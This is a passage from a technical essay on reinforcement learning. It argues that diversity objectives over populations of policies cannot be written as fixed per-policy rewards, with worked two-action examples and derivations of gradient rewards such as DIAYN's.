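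Representing preferences by a plain sum requires further conditions. In *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*, Debreu (1959) showed that such a sum exists if preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, at least three goods matter, and every subset of the goods is preferentially independent of the rest. Wakker (1988) later generalised a theorem of Debreu's on such sums in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*. These theorems require the set of options for each good to be connected. The polytope of occupancy measures for each policy is connected, so the theorems cover continuous objectives for three or more policies. With only two goods or two policies, independence is not enough, and preferences must also satisfy the Thomsen condition.

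### The cross-difference test

A short calculation tests whether F can have the same values as a sum of separate scores. Take two behaviours a and b and compute

F(a, b) + F(b, a) − F(a, a) − F(b, b).

If F(x, y) = J₁(x) + J₂(y), each of J₁(a), J₁(b), J₂(a) and J₂(b) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the result is 0. For the squared distance in the two-action example it is

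2 + 2 − 0 − 0 = 4.

The number also limits how well a sum of separate scores can approximate F. If the sum is within ε of F for all four pairs, the four errors add up to at most 4ε, so ε must be at least 1. A constant total of 1, which ignores both policies, is also within 1 of F for every pair. So no sum of separate scores has a smaller worst-case error than this constant.

Any part of F that is a sum of separate scores contributes zero to the cross-difference. The squared distance differs from twice the negative correlation only by terms that each depend on one policy, so its cross-difference is 4, twice the negative correlation's 2. Pooled entropy and mutual information differ only by the policies' own entropies, so both have a cross-difference of 2 log 2, or about 1.39. Adding a fixed task reward to any of these objectives therefore leaves the cross-difference unchanged.

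The test therefore detects coupling between the policies, not curvature. Negative correlation fails it despite having no curvature in either policy's occupancy measure. The lemma that Zahavy and colleagues prove for single-policy objectives, by contrast, depends on curvature.

For two policies, the test also works in the other direction. If the four-term expression is zero for every choice of two behaviours x and x₀ for policy 1 and two behaviours y and y₀ for policy 2, then

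F(x, y) = F(x, y₀) + F(x₀, y) − F(x₀, y₀),

which is a sum of separate scores once x₀ and y₀ are fixed. The scores come from a Markov reward if F is also linear in each occupancy measure.

A nonzero cross-difference shows that fixed rewards for each policy cannot sum to F, but their sum may still rank the pairs in the same order. Suppose each policy scores 2 for a and 1 for b, and F is the square of the sum of the scores. Then F is 16 for (a, a), 9 for each mixed pair and 4 for (b, b), so the cross-difference is 9 + 9 − 16 − 4 = −2. F still ranks the pairs as the sum does. Proving that no fixed rewards give the same ranking therefore requires a preference reversal.

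### Optimal populations form a product set

A designer might not care about the ranking as long as training leads to the right optimal populations. But separate scores strongly restrict which populations can be optimal together.

Suppose some population has the highest total. Then each of its policies must have the highest possible score Jᵢ, because otherwise one could replace that policy with a better-scoring one and raise the total. Conversely, any population in which every policy has its highest possible score reaches the same total. Let Mᵢ be the set of behaviours with the highest score for policy i. The optimal populations are then exactly those that take one member from each set:

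M₁ × M₂ × … × Mₙ.

This is a product set, and the choice in one slot places no restriction on the choice in any other.

*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves a version of this result for agents in a shared environment. This property makes QMIX practical because it avoids a search through all the joint actions, but it is also the obstacle to expressing diversity.

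All the objectives in the previous section's table are symmetric, which means reordering the policies doesn't change F. Let (x₁, …, xₙ) be an optimal population for a symmetric F. Every reordering of it is also optimal, so each xₖ appears in each slot of some optimal population. If fixed scores had the same optima as F, every xₖ would belong to every Mᵢ, and the clone population (xₖ, …, xₖ) would be optimal too. So if at least one of these clone populations is not optimal for F, no fixed scores have the same optima as F.

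In the two-action example, the pairs (a, b) and (b, a) maximize the squared distance. If fixed scores make both pairs optimal, M₁ and M₂ must each contain both a and b. The product set M₁ × M₂ then also contains (a, a) and (b, b), which have a squared distance of zero.

The problem grows with the number of policies. Suppose a population of ten policies is best when each policy has a different one of ten particular behaviours. There are 10!, or 3,628,800, such populations, but the smallest product set that contains them all has 10¹⁰ members. If each policy settles at random on one of its ten equally good behaviours, the chance that all ten differ is about 0.04%.

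Fixed rewards also fail for objectives whose optimal sets can include clones. With pooled entropy, both (1, 0) and the pair of clones with p = 0.5 are optimal. Fixed scores with the same optima would also make (1, 1) optimal, but its pooled entropy is zero. The squared nearest-neighbour objective for three policies on a line is highest when two are at one end and the third is at the other. Fixed scores would then also make it optimal to put all three at the same end, where the objective is zero. In the two-action example, every objective in the table has an optimal pair containing at least one policy that is not optimal when paired with a copy of itself, so fixed rewards fail for all eight.

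The conclusion still holds if the total can stay flat, but never fall, when a score rises, as is the case when the total is the lowest of the scores. More populations can then tie for the highest total, and the optima need not form a product set. But if both diverse pairs are optimal, at least one pair of clones is too, because J₁ is at least as high for one of the two actions as for the other. If that action is a, changing policy 1 from b to a turns (b, a) into (a, a) without lowering the total. If it is b, changing policy 1 from a to b turns (a, b) into (b, b), again without lowering the total.

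Skalse and Abate prove a parallel result for a single policy, with states in place of the population's slots. A set of policies is the complete set of optimal policies for some Markov reward only if one can build it by listing the allowed actions in each state and admitting every policy that keeps to the lists. "Always go in the same direction" fails this test. Always going north and always going east are both acceptable, so the lists must allow both actions in every state, but then they also admit a policy that goes north in one state and east in another. The exclusive-or task of Abel and colleagues, which requires a different action in each of two states, fails for the same reason.

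### When the task reward outweighs diversity

The proofs apply to an objective that combines diversity with the task reward only if the diversity term is large enough to matter. Take the task rewards of 3 for a and 1 for b, and add the squared distance with a weight c. The combined objective is

2 + 2p₁ + 2p₂ + 2c(p₁ − p₂)².

It gives 6 to (a, a), 4 + 2c to each diverse pair and 2 to (b, b).

If c is below 0.5, raising either policy's probability of a always raises the objective, whatever the other policy does, so there is no reversal. A fixed reward for a then gives the same ranking, provided the total can be any function that rises with each score. If c is between 0.5 and 1, the population (a, a) is still the only optimum, so a fixed reward for a has the same optimum, but it no longer gives the same ranking because the effect of raising p₁ can depend on policy 2. With c = 0.75, raising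 p₁ from 0 to 0.2 lowers the objective from 5.5 to 5.36 if policy 2 always takes a, but raises it from 2 to 2.46 if policy 2 always takes b.

At c = 1, the populations (a, a), (a, b) and (b, a) tie for the best score, 6. Any fixed scores that made all three optimal would also make (b, b) optimal, but (b, b) scores only 2. When c is above 1, only the diverse pairs, (a, b) and (b, a), are optimal.

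### Scores that depend on history

Neither proof relies on Jᵢ being linear in dᵢ. The preference reversal and product set arguments apply to any function of one policy's behaviour. Allowing non-Markov rewards therefore doesn't help express diversity, although it helps a great deal with goals for a single policy.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) starts from preferences over probability distributions of histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. If the preferences satisfy the four standard axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, some utility function u represents them. The agent's reward at each step can then be the amount by which that step raises the utility of its history so far. This reward generally depends on the whole history. A Markov reward exists only if the preferences also satisfy a fifth axiom, which governs how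 much a delay changes the strength of a preference.

A history-dependent reward can give policy 2 a bonus for alternating between a and b, or for taking the same action throughout. But policy 2's history comes from its own copy of the environment and contains no information about policy 1. A reward computed from that history is the same whether policy 1 plays a or b, so it cannot produce the preference reversal that diversity requires.

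The two-action example shows how nonlinear scores fail. Let each policy's score be (pᵢ − 0.5)², which is highest at pᵢ = 0 and pᵢ = 1 and lowest at pᵢ = 0.5. No Markov reward can produce this score. Maximizing it makes each policy commit to one of the two actions, but both policies can commit to the same one. The optimal populations are (a, a), (a, b), (b, a) and (b, b), and the two policies are identical in (a, a) and (b, b).

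### The objection from assigned roles

An obvious reply is to use the indexed rewards described earlier, which give policy 1 a reward of 1 for a and policy 2 a reward of 1 for b. Training then leads to (a, b).

These rewards express diversity only in that their one optimum, (a, b), is a diverse pair. The total is 2 for (a, b), 1 for each pair of identical policies and 0 for (b, a). The rewards therefore rank (b, a) below the pairs of identical policies, even though it is just as diverse as (a, b).

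The method extends to any list of deterministic policies, because the construction of Skalse and Abate can give each policy its own target. But before writing the rewards, the designer has to know each target's action in every state and that the targets differ from one another, so the method requires the set of policies that the diversity objective was meant to find.

The objection has some merit. If a designer needs only one diverse pair, the finished robots are no worse when the rewards exclude the swap. If people already have a list of behaviours, such as the named gaits of four-legged animals, assigning one to each robot may be simpler than optimising diversity, though the rewards then don't cover behaviours that are not on the list.

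Ranking the swap last can also disrupt training. Suppose the policies start near (b, a). They are already almost as different as possible, yet the assigned rewards push policy 1 towards a and policy 2 towards b. If the two probabilities change at the same speed, the policies become identical at p = 0.5 before they separate again in the other order.

The designer could avoid this by choosing each policy's reward only after seeing what the previous one learned. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026), a case study on automated testing of the ice-hockey game NHL26, takes this approach. It trains agents one after another and removes the reward for strategies that resemble those an earlier agent found. It compares strategies by the agent's final state, which must differ from those of earlier agents by a minimum amount. An agent trained this way doesn't need a role chosen in advance, because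 its reward depends on what the earlier agents learned.

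## Why the standard proof for single-policy objectives does not carry over

The best-known proof that some goals cannot be written as a fixed reward concerns a single policy. It is Lemma 1 of *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy et al.), which studies convex MDPs, the problem of minimising a convex function f of one policy's occupancy measure d. Several diversity objectives are also convex in each policy's occupancy measure. But the lemma's proof works only when every optimal policy acts at random, so it does not apply to most diversity objectives, which have an optimal population in which no policy acts at random.

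### Lemma 1 and its proof

Zahavy and colleagues prove that, for some decision process and some convex f, no Markov reward r satisfies

argmax r · d = argmin f(d).

Each side of the lemma's statement is a set of optimal occupancy measures, so the lemma rules out what the previous section called "same optima". The proof is that every reward has a deterministic optimal policy, while some functions f have none. Its example is negative entropy, which a policy minimises by spreading its time as evenly as it can.

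In the two-action example, entropy is maximized only at p = 0.5, but no fixed reward has p = 0.5 as its only optimum.

The lemma doesn't cover every convex f. Suppose f is the squared distance between the policy's occupancy measure and that of an expert it should imitate. If the expert always takes a, the only minimum is p = 1, and a reward of 1 for a and 0 for b has the same optimum. If the expert takes a 70% of the time, the only minimum is p = 0.7, and no fixed reward has that as its only optimum. The two versions of f are equally curved and differ only in whether the best policy has to mix its actions.

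Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024), in *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory*, restate the lemma for concave functions that a policy maximises and examine what this implies for inferring a goal from behaviour. In their example, a ship's captain receives a reward of 10, 5 or 1 for reaching one of three ports, and −100 for entering shark-filled water. The best route leads to the first port, but a captain prone to mistakes heads for the second, where mistakes do less harm. They model such a captain as maximising return minus a penalty for departing from low-effort habits. Standard inference looks for fixed rewards under which the observed policy is optimal, so it rules out the captain's true reward.

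### The step that fails for diversity

Squared distance and mutual information are convex in each policy's occupancy measure, but the designer wants to maximise them. Zahavy and colleagues point out in their paper on successor features that the difference between maximising and minimising matters once the reward depends on the policy. It would not matter for a fixed reward, because a linear function stays linear when its sign changes.

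Because F is convex, some optimal population consists entirely of deterministic policies. As with mutual information earlier, F reaches its maximum at a corner of the polytope when only one policy can change. Starting from any optimal population, one can therefore move each policy in turn to a corner, where it is deterministic, without lowering F.

The argument covers summed squared distances, mutual information and negative correlation, since a linear function is also convex. The second step of Lemma 1's proof is false for all three. In the two-action example, the pair (a, b) is optimal for all three objectives, and both policies are deterministic.

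We can still use the linearity of returns to show that fixed rewards fail. If two populations both have the highest total return, so does every weighted average of them. Fixed rewards that made (a, b) and (b, a) optimal would therefore also make their midpoint optimal, where both policies have p = 0.5, so the squared distance between them is zero. This argument works only for Markov rewards, while the product-set argument in the previous section also covers scores that depend on history.

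### Curvature and coupling

Fixed rewards can fail to express an objective because it is curved in one policy's occupancy measure or because it couples the policies. In the two-action example, the second derivative in p₁ measures curvature, and the mixed second derivative in p₁ and p₂ measures coupling. The table below and its arithmetic do not come from a published source. In the last row, m is the average of p₁ and p₂.

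| Objective for two policies | Curvature in p₁ | Coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of task returns | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of the policies' own entropies | −1/(p₁(1 − p₁)) | 0 |
| Negative correlation | 0 | −2 |
| Squared distance | 4 | −4 |
| Pooled entropy | −1/(4m(1 − m)) | −1/(4m(1 − m)) |

The cross-difference test detects only the coupling column, because the cross-difference is the negative of the integral of the mixed derivative over all pairs (p₁, p₂).

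The sum of two policies' entropies is nonlinear in each policy, but none of its terms depends on both. Lemma 1 applies to this sum because each policy's only optimum is p = 0.5. Yet the pair can reach the optimum without either policy having information about the other, if each trains on its own entropy, which is a nonlinear score of its own behaviour. Diversity cannot be expressed by scores that each depend on only one policy, even if they are nonlinear.

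With negative correlation, however, Zahavy and colleagues note that the next policy faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem when the set contains only one earlier policy. If that earlier policy has successor features ψₖ, the reward for the next policy is w · φ(s, a) with w = −ψₖ. They contrast this with an earlier method that drew w at random from a fixed distribution.

In the two-action example with one-hot features, if the partner stays at p₂ = 0.2, policy 1's reward is −0.2 for a and −0.8 for b. If the partner stays at 0.8, the two values swap. Policy 1 has a fixed reward in each case, but no single reward is correct in both, and no fixed rewards have the same optima as the whole objective.

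A theorem about a single occupancy measure can't reveal this problem, because with the other policies held fixed, negative correlation is linear in the remaining policy's occupancy measure and can therefore be written as a fixed reward. The problem appears only when we compare the rewards for different choices of the other policies.

The squared distance between two policies' ψ has both curvature, from the squared length of each ψ, and coupling, from their inner product.

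### Freezing the gradient at an optimum

Suppose policy i has occupancy measure d* in an optimal population. Let g be its gradient reward at that point, meaning the derivative of F with respect to the policy's occupancy measure. If g is frozen and policy i trains from scratch with g as its fixed reward, whether it returns to d* depends on whether the objective is entropy or diversity. The comparison below is an original derivation, not taken from a published source.

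If F is differentiable, d* is always one of the best policies under g. Otherwise some other d would earn more, and a small step from d* towards d would raise F. The remaining question is whether other policies tie with d*.

The gradient of the entropy −Σ d log d has entries −log d(s, a) − 1, which are all equal when d is uniform. In the two-action example, both actions then earn a reward of about −0.31, so every policy is optimal. The same is true of the entropy of action choices, averaged over the states a policy visits. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) derives a gradient for this entropy that amounts to a reward of −log π(a | s), which equals log |A| everywhere if the policy is uniform.

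The gradient reward can be the same for both actions even when the optimum isn't uniform. If entropy is added to task rewards of 3 for a and 1 for b, the best p is about 0.88, where the gradient reward is 2.13 for both actions because b's larger entropy bonus exactly offsets its smaller task reward. More generally, every policy has the same return under g whenever d* lies inside the polytope rather than on its boundary. One can then step away from d* in either of two opposite directions. If one step lowered the return under g, the other would raise it, which can't happen at an optimum, so both leave it unchanged.

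Zahavy and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their lemma. Their method pairs the policy with a second player that chooses the reward, and they warn that even this player's optimal reward is not enough to recover the best policy in general. They therefore average a sequence of policies, and the average converges to a solution of the convex MDP. Averaging works for entropy because always taking a and always taking b average to p = 0.5, where entropy is highest. But averaging can eliminate diversity. If the other policy has p = 0.5, each of those deterministic policies is at squared distance 0.5 from it, while their average is at squared distance 0.

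Now let F be convex in policy i's occupancy measure. A convex function never falls below its tangent, so

F(d) ≥ F(d*) + g · (d − d*)

for every d, with the other policies held at the optimum. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use this inequality to define a subgradient, which replaces the gradient where a convex function has a kink, so the argument extends to such functions. Rearranging, and using the fact that d* is optimal, gives

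g · d* − g · d ≥ F(d*) − F(d) ≥ 0.

If F is strictly convex in d, the first inequality is strict for every d other than d*, so the optimal policy is the unique best response to the frozen reward. The inequality also implies that, if the other policies stay at their optimum, an imperfectly trained policy whose return under g is within ε of the best lowers F by at most ε.

For the squared distance at (a, b), the frozen reward of policy 1 is 2(d₁ − d₂), which is 2 for a and −2 for b. Policy 2 has the opposite reward. These rewards match the assigned roles from the previous section except in scale, so they have the same single optimum and the same drawbacks. A frozen reward can therefore single out one diverse population, but at an entropy optimum it may not single out any population.

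This success doesn't help much in finding diverse policies, because the designer can't write g down until the optimal population has been found. A gradient from some other population may be useless. For example, if the two policies are identical, the gradient 2(d₁ − d₂) is zero, so using it as a reward doesn't favor any change to either policy.

Those identical policies also show how diversity differs from concave objectives. Çelikok and colleagues use a theorem by Geist and others that treats maximizing a concave objective F as a game with reward ∇F(d). In this game, a policy is optimal exactly when it is a best response to its own gradient reward. With squared distance, the optimal policies are best responses to their gradient rewards, but two identical policies are too, even though they have the lowest possible score.

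The optimal policy may not be unique. Squared distance is strictly convex in the successor features ψ but not always in d, so policies with equal successor features score equally. The trotting and pacing robots from the first section might be an example.

If F is convex but not strictly convex, other policies can tie with d* under the frozen reward. The tangent inequality shows that such a policy also has the highest F if the other policies stay fixed, but this may not hold if two policies switch at once. For example, suppose F is the negative correlation between two policies over three actions, a, b and c, and policy 1 always takes a while policy 2 always takes c. The frozen reward for policy 1 is 0 for a and b and −1 for c, and the frozen reward for policy 2 is −1 for a and 0 for b and c. Either policy can switch to b without losing return or diversity. If both switch, they become identical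 and F falls from 0, its highest value, to −1, its lowest.

The guarantee doesn't cover the squared nearest-neighbour distance with three or more policies, because that objective is not convex. For example, three policies spaced evenly on a line are a local maximum. The objective's slope with respect to the middle policy's position is positive just left of the midpoint and negative just right of it. If the reward is fixed using the slope on either side, maximizing it moves the middle policy all the way to one end, where it duplicates another policy.

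The Van der Waals variant fails even at a global optimum. When every policy is at the target distance ℓ₀ from its nearest neighbour, the derivative of each term is zero, so the frozen reward is zero for every action. A population of identical policies therefore earns as much under this reward as the optimal population.

### Fixed Lagrange multipliers

A similar mistake occurs in constrained reinforcement learning, where a policy maximises r₀ · d subject to r₁ · d ≥ θ. The usual method adds λ(r₁ · d − θ) to the objective, where the Lagrange multiplier λ sets the penalty for missing the threshold. Even with the optimal multiplier λ*, dropping the constraint and training on the fixed reward r₀ + λ*r₁ can fail. As in Lemma 1, this is because the problem may require a policy that acts at random. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue et al., 2023) discusses this mistake under the name "scalarization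 fallacy".

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives an example with two states, left and right, where only the reward from the first step counts. From the left state, the agent can stay, which earns 0 under both rewards, or move right, which earns 1 under r₀ and −1 under r₁. In the right state, it can only stay, which earns 1 under both rewards. The return under r₁ must be at least zero.

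Szepesvári does not specify the starting probabilities. If the agent starts on the left with probability 0.75, the best policy that satisfies the constraint stays there with probability 2/3. The optimal multiplier is 1, so moving right earns 1 − 1 = 0 under the combined reward, the same as staying. Every policy therefore ties under the combined reward, including one that always moves, which violates the constraint, and one that always stays, which earns 0.25 under r₀ when 0.5 is possible.

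Szepesvári compares this with rock-paper-scissors. If Bob picks each move with equal probability, Alice does equally well whatever she plays. But if she plays anything other than the uniform strategy, Bob can change his own strategy and win on average. Similarly, the right policy for a constrained problem has to remain good when the multiplier can change in response to it, and a frozen multiplier can't change. Choosing a different fixed multiplier doesn't always help either. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives an example where no linear combination of the rewards can induce the optimal policy.

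Fixed multipliers do work in some cases. Moskovitz and colleagues note that when a threshold is close to the highest or lowest possible value, one reward dominates and a fixed reward gives nearly the right policy. They saw this with a simulated walker that had to keep its height below various limits.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider problems that subtract a strictly convex penalty, such as negative entropy, from the return. They prove that if the set of policies that meet the constraints satisfies a standard condition, fixing the multiplier at its optimal value gives a problem with exactly the same solution as the constrained one. Without strict convexity, they prove only that the constrained solutions are among the solutions of the fixed-multiplier problem.

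In the two-action example, suppose the task rewards are 3 and 1 and p must be at most 0.6. Without entropy in the objective, the multiplier lowers the reward for a from 3 to 1, and every policy has the same return. With entropy, the multiplier lowers the reward for a only to about 1.41, and p = 0.6 is the unique optimum. But the policy is then maximising return plus entropy, so the fixed reward has not replaced the curved part of the objective.

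The fallacy matters for diversity because methods such as DOMiNO require a near-optimal return. In the two-action example with the 90% requirement, the squared distance is greatest for pairs such as p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0.85. At this pair, the frozen gradient reward of policy 2 is −0.3 for a and 0.3 for b. If the return requirement remains a constraint, p₂ = 0.85 is the unique best response, as the tangent inequality predicts. If a fixed multiplier of 0.3 replaces the constraint, the combined reward is 0.6 for both actions, so policy 2 could always take a, which copies policy 1, or always take b, which earns a return of 1, below the required 2.7.

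The reasoning behind Lemma 1 does apply to this constrained problem, since the best pair includes a policy that has to mix its actions. But the need to mix comes from the return requirement, and a similar constraint can make mixing necessary for a single policy too.

In their paper on successor features, Zahavy and colleagues cite the fallacy as a reason not to combine the diversity and task rewards with fixed weights, as several earlier methods had done. Instead, they adjust the multiplier during training. They also found that the diversity reward sometimes directly opposes the task reward. They argue that the constrained method still returns good policies in that case, even if they are not diverse, while a fixed weighting may swing between the two goals.

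## How the gradient of a diversity objective becomes a reward

A reward frozen at the optimum can single out a diverse population, but nobody can write it down before finding that population. The usual alternative is to compute a reward from whatever population training has reached so far, let each policy take a small step on it, and then compute it again. For policy i, this gradient reward is

rᵢ(s, a) = ∂F / ∂dᵢ(s, a),

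evaluated at the current occupancy measures. In the DOMiNO paper, Zahavy and colleagues present this as a general recipe, in which a designer picks a diversity objective and gives an existing learning program its gradient as the reward. The worked numbers below do not come from a published source, and neither do the derivations unless the text names one.

### The chain rule

Let θᵢ be the parameters of policy i, such as the weights of a neural network. Changing θᵢ changes how often policy i visits each state-action pair. It changes no other policy's occupancy measure, because the policies train in separate copies of the environment. The chain rule therefore gives

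∂F/∂θᵢ = Σ [∂F/∂dᵢ(s, a)] [∂dᵢ(s, a)/∂θᵢ],  summed over all pairs (s, a).

With an ordinary reward r, the return is Σ r(s, a) dᵢ(s, a), and its gradient is

Σ r(s, a) [∂dᵢ(s, a)/∂θᵢ].

The two expressions are equal if r(s, a) is ∂F/∂dᵢ(s, a) at the current population. An ordinary policy-gradient method can therefore increase F. It runs the policy, adds up the rewards that follow each action, and makes actions with high totals more likely. It works the same way whether the environment supplies the rewards or a program computes them.

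Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning* for any smooth function F of a single policy's occupancy measure. They call the gradient of F a pseudo-reward because it depends on the occupancy measure, which their method has to estimate. In each round, the method makes this estimate and then takes one policy-gradient step. It needs the pseudo-reward only at the state-action pairs the policy has just visited, so it never has to compute the pseudo-reward for every pair. If F is linear, its gradient is constant and the method doesn't need the estimate.

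*Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2020) gives a more complicated version of this formula. It expresses the gradient as the solution of a saddle-point problem, in which a quantity is minimised over one set of variables and maximised over another. Barakat and colleagues credit the simpler version to a paper from 2021. *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2022) gives an algorithm that updates the occupancy estimate, the reward and the policy after every action.

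A requirement on the task return can be handled in the same way. If μᵢ is the multiplier for policy i's requirement, the chain rule adds μᵢ times the task reward to rᵢ. DOMiNO instead takes a weighted average of the diversity and task rewards, with weights between 0 and 1, so that a large multiplier can't make the total reward very large.

### The reward for squared distance

Half the squared distance between two policies is

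F = ½‖ψ₁ − ψ₂‖².

Raising d₁(s, a) by a small amount adds that amount times φ(s, a) to ψ₁. The gradient reward of policy 1 is therefore

r₁(s, a) = φ(s, a) · (ψ₁ − ψ₂),

and policy 2's reward is φ(s, a) · (ψ₂ − ψ₁). Without the ½ in F, both rewards double. In the DOMiNO paper, Zahavy and colleagues start from the full squared distance but leave out the 2. This has no effect on which policies earn more under the diversity reward alone. It does matter when a designer adds the diversity reward to a task reward with fixed weights.

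In the two-action example with one-hot features, let p₁ = 0.7 and p₂ = 0.4. Then ψ₁ − ψ₂ = (0.3, −0.3), so policy 1's reward is 0.3 for a and −0.3 for b. If policy 2 moves to p₂ = 0.9 while policy 1 stays the same, policy 1's reward becomes −0.2 for a and 0.2 for b, so policy 1 should now increase its probability of b rather than a.

Here F = (p₁ − p₂)², so its slope in p₁ at the first pair is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The chain rule gives the same slope, because raising p₁ moves probability from b to a, and a's reward is 0.6 higher than b's.

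The program must treat the reward as a constant when it differentiates the return. With p₂ = 0.4, policy 1's return under its own gradient reward is (p₁ − p₂)(2p₁ − 1). At p₁ = 0.7, the slope should be 0.6, but the program gets 1.0 if it also differentiates the p₁ inside the reward. The return at that point is 0.12, while F is 0.09, so a policy's return under this reward does not measure the population's diversity.

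The reward depends only on the features of the current state and action and on one average feature vector per policy, which DOMiNO keeps as a running average. The features can be joint positions and velocities, or learned features output by an inner part of the policy's own network. Zahavy and colleagues compared the two on the standing task over 20 training runs. Measured in joint features, diversity was 1.21 after training on joint features and 1.01 after training on learned features. Measured in learned features, it was 2.14 after training on joint features and 2.35 after training on learned features. In both cases, training on the other features still gave most of the diversity.

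### Dependence on the other policies and on the policy itself

The reward φ · (ψ₁ − ψ₂) depends on ψ₂ because of coupling and on ψ₁ because of curvature, so a change in either policy can change it. The table shows how much policy 1's reward for a exceeds its reward for b. Only policy 2 changes in the second column of numbers, and only policy 1 changes in the third, which separates the two effects.

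| Objective | p₁ = 0.7, p₂ = 0.4 | p₁ = 0.7, p₂ = 0.9 | p₁ = 0.2, p₂ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the policies' own entropies | −0.85 | −0.85 | 1.39 |
| Negative correlation | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| Half the squared distance | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Pooled entropy | −0.10 | −0.69 | 0.42 |

When the objective uses the policies' own entropies, policy 1's reward changes during training but can be computed without any information about policy 2. When the objective is negative correlation, policy 1's reward is −φ · ψ₂, which stays fixed as long as policy 2 does. A changing reward therefore does not by itself show that an objective measures diversity.

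Depending on the diversity objective, a policy's reward for an action can rise or fall as the policy takes that action more often. Under squared distance, if policy 1's probability of a rises from 0.7 to 0.8 while policy 2's stays at 0.4, policy 1's reward for a rises from 0.3 to 0.4, so the policy tends to commit to one action. Under entropy, the reward for a is −log p₁ − 1, which falls from −0.64 to −0.78 with the same change and pushes the policy towards a mixture.

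Training the policies one after another removes the first kind of change, because the earlier policies stay fixed while a new one learns. In their paper on successor features, Zahavy and colleagues test two rewards that depend only on the earlier policies. The first comes from the correlation score described earlier and uses the average of the earlier ψ's, so two earlier policies with opposite ψ's cancel out and no longer affect the reward. The second avoids this by taking, in each state, the smallest of the values −φ · ψₖ over the earlier policies k. On the walker's standing task, the second reward produced more varied behaviour.

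### Small steps and complete solutions

The gradient describes F only near the current population. If policy i moves from d to d′ while the others stay fixed, F changes by about rᵢ · (d′ − d), with an error that shrinks faster than the step. A small enough step that raises the return under the gradient reward therefore also raises F. A policy that trains to optimality on the frozen reward can end up far from d, where the estimate may be badly wrong.

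If two policies take a with probabilities p₁ = 0.7 and p₂ = 0.4, together they take it 55% of the time, so a reward based on pooled entropy gives policy 1 slightly more for b. Moving p₁ to 0.6 evens out the mixture and raises the pooled entropy from 0.688 to its maximum, 0.693. But the best policy under the frozen reward always takes b, which makes p₁ = 0 and lowers the pooled entropy to 0.500.

One remedy is to solve the frozen problem and then move only part of the way towards its solution. In the example, a seventh of the way is exactly right. The Frank–Wolfe algorithm does this. In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy and colleagues show that the algorithm is a special case of their method of averaging policies.

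Objectives that are convex in policy i's occupancy measure don't have this problem of overshooting. If d′ is optimal under the frozen reward, the tangent inequality from the previous section gives

F(d′) ≥ F(d) + rᵢ · (d′ − d) ≥ F(d).

Solving the frozen problem therefore can't lower F if the other policies stay fixed. Summed squared distances and mutual information are jointly convex in all the occupancy measures, so with these objectives all the policies can switch to their best responses at once without lowering F. Negative correlation is linear in each policy but not jointly convex, so simultaneous switches can lower F. For example, at p₁ = 0.7 and p₂ = 0.6, each policy's best response is to always take b, but if both switch, F falls from −0.54 to −1.

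Even when F can't fall, the result may be far from the best available. Suppose p₁ = 0.7 and policy 2 stays at 0.6. The frozen reward for half the squared distance is 0.1 for a and −0.1 for b, so policy 1 learns to always take a, and F rises from 0.01 to 0.16. Always taking b would have raised F to 0.36, but the gradient at p₁ = 0.7 points toward a.

Barakat and colleagues prove bounds on how far their method is from the global optimum when the objective is concave. For other objectives, they show only that the method approaches a point where the gradient is nearly zero, and a population of clones can be such a point. In the DOMiNO paper, Zahavy and colleagues acknowledge that the theory of convex MDPs does not cover their diversity objectives. They use algorithms from that theory anyway and rely on experiments to show that the algorithms work.

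### Mutual information and the DIAYN reward

Mutual information is

I = Σ q(k) Σ dₖ(s) log( dₖ(s) / m(s) ),

where m(s) = Σ q(k) dₖ(s) is the mixture. The occupancy measure of policy z appears in its own term of the first sum and, through the mixture m, in every other policy's term. The derivative therefore has two parts.

Differentiating policy z's own term with respect to d_z(s) gives

q(z) [ log( d_z(s)/m(s) ) + 1 − q(z | s) ],

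where q(z | s) is again the probability that policy z is acting, given the state s. The term for another policy k changes only because m changes, and contributes −q(z) q(k | s). The probabilities q(k | s) of all the other policies add up to 1 − q(z | s), so together these terms contribute

−q(z) [ 1 − q(z | s) ].

This exactly cancels the last part of policy z's own term. By Bayes' rule, what remains is

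r_z(s) = q(z) [ log q(z | s) − log q(z) ].

This is the reward DIAYN uses, apart from the weight q(z). Each policy gets more reward in states where an observer would recognise it. If all n policies are equally likely, the weight is 1/n for each and doesn't change which policies are best under the reward.

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* gives this derivation. In a footnote, Zahavy and colleagues say that an earlier version of the paper mistakenly left out the derivatives of the other policies' terms, so its reward had an extra "gradient correction term". Including those derivatives cancels the extra term and gives the standard DIAYN reward.

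If we mistakenly leave out the other policies' terms, and ignore the weight, the reward becomes log q(z | s) − log q(z) + 1 − q(z | s). With two equally likely policies, a state in which the observer is 90% sure of seeing policy z should earn 0.59, and one in which it is 10% sure should earn −1.61. The incomplete formula gives 0.69 and −0.71, which shrinks the gap from 2.20 to 1.40. It still ranks states in the right order, because log x − x rises as x goes from 0 to 1, but a policy that has to trade several states against each other could make the wrong choice.

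In the two-action example, the reward has to depend on actions instead of states. With p₁ = 0.7 and p₂ = 0.4, and leaving out the weight, policy 1 receives log(0.7/0.55) = 0.24 for a and log(0.3/0.45) = −0.41 for b. If p₂ rises to 0.9, the rewards become −0.13 for a and 0.41 for b. The preferred action switches from a to b, as it does under squared distance.

In large environments, nobody can compute q(z | s) exactly, so DIAYN trains a classifier, called the discriminator, to guess the policy from the state. Putting the classifier's guesses c(z | s) in place of q(z | s) gives

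Σ q(z) Σ d_z(s) [ log c(z | s) − log q(z) ] ≤ I,

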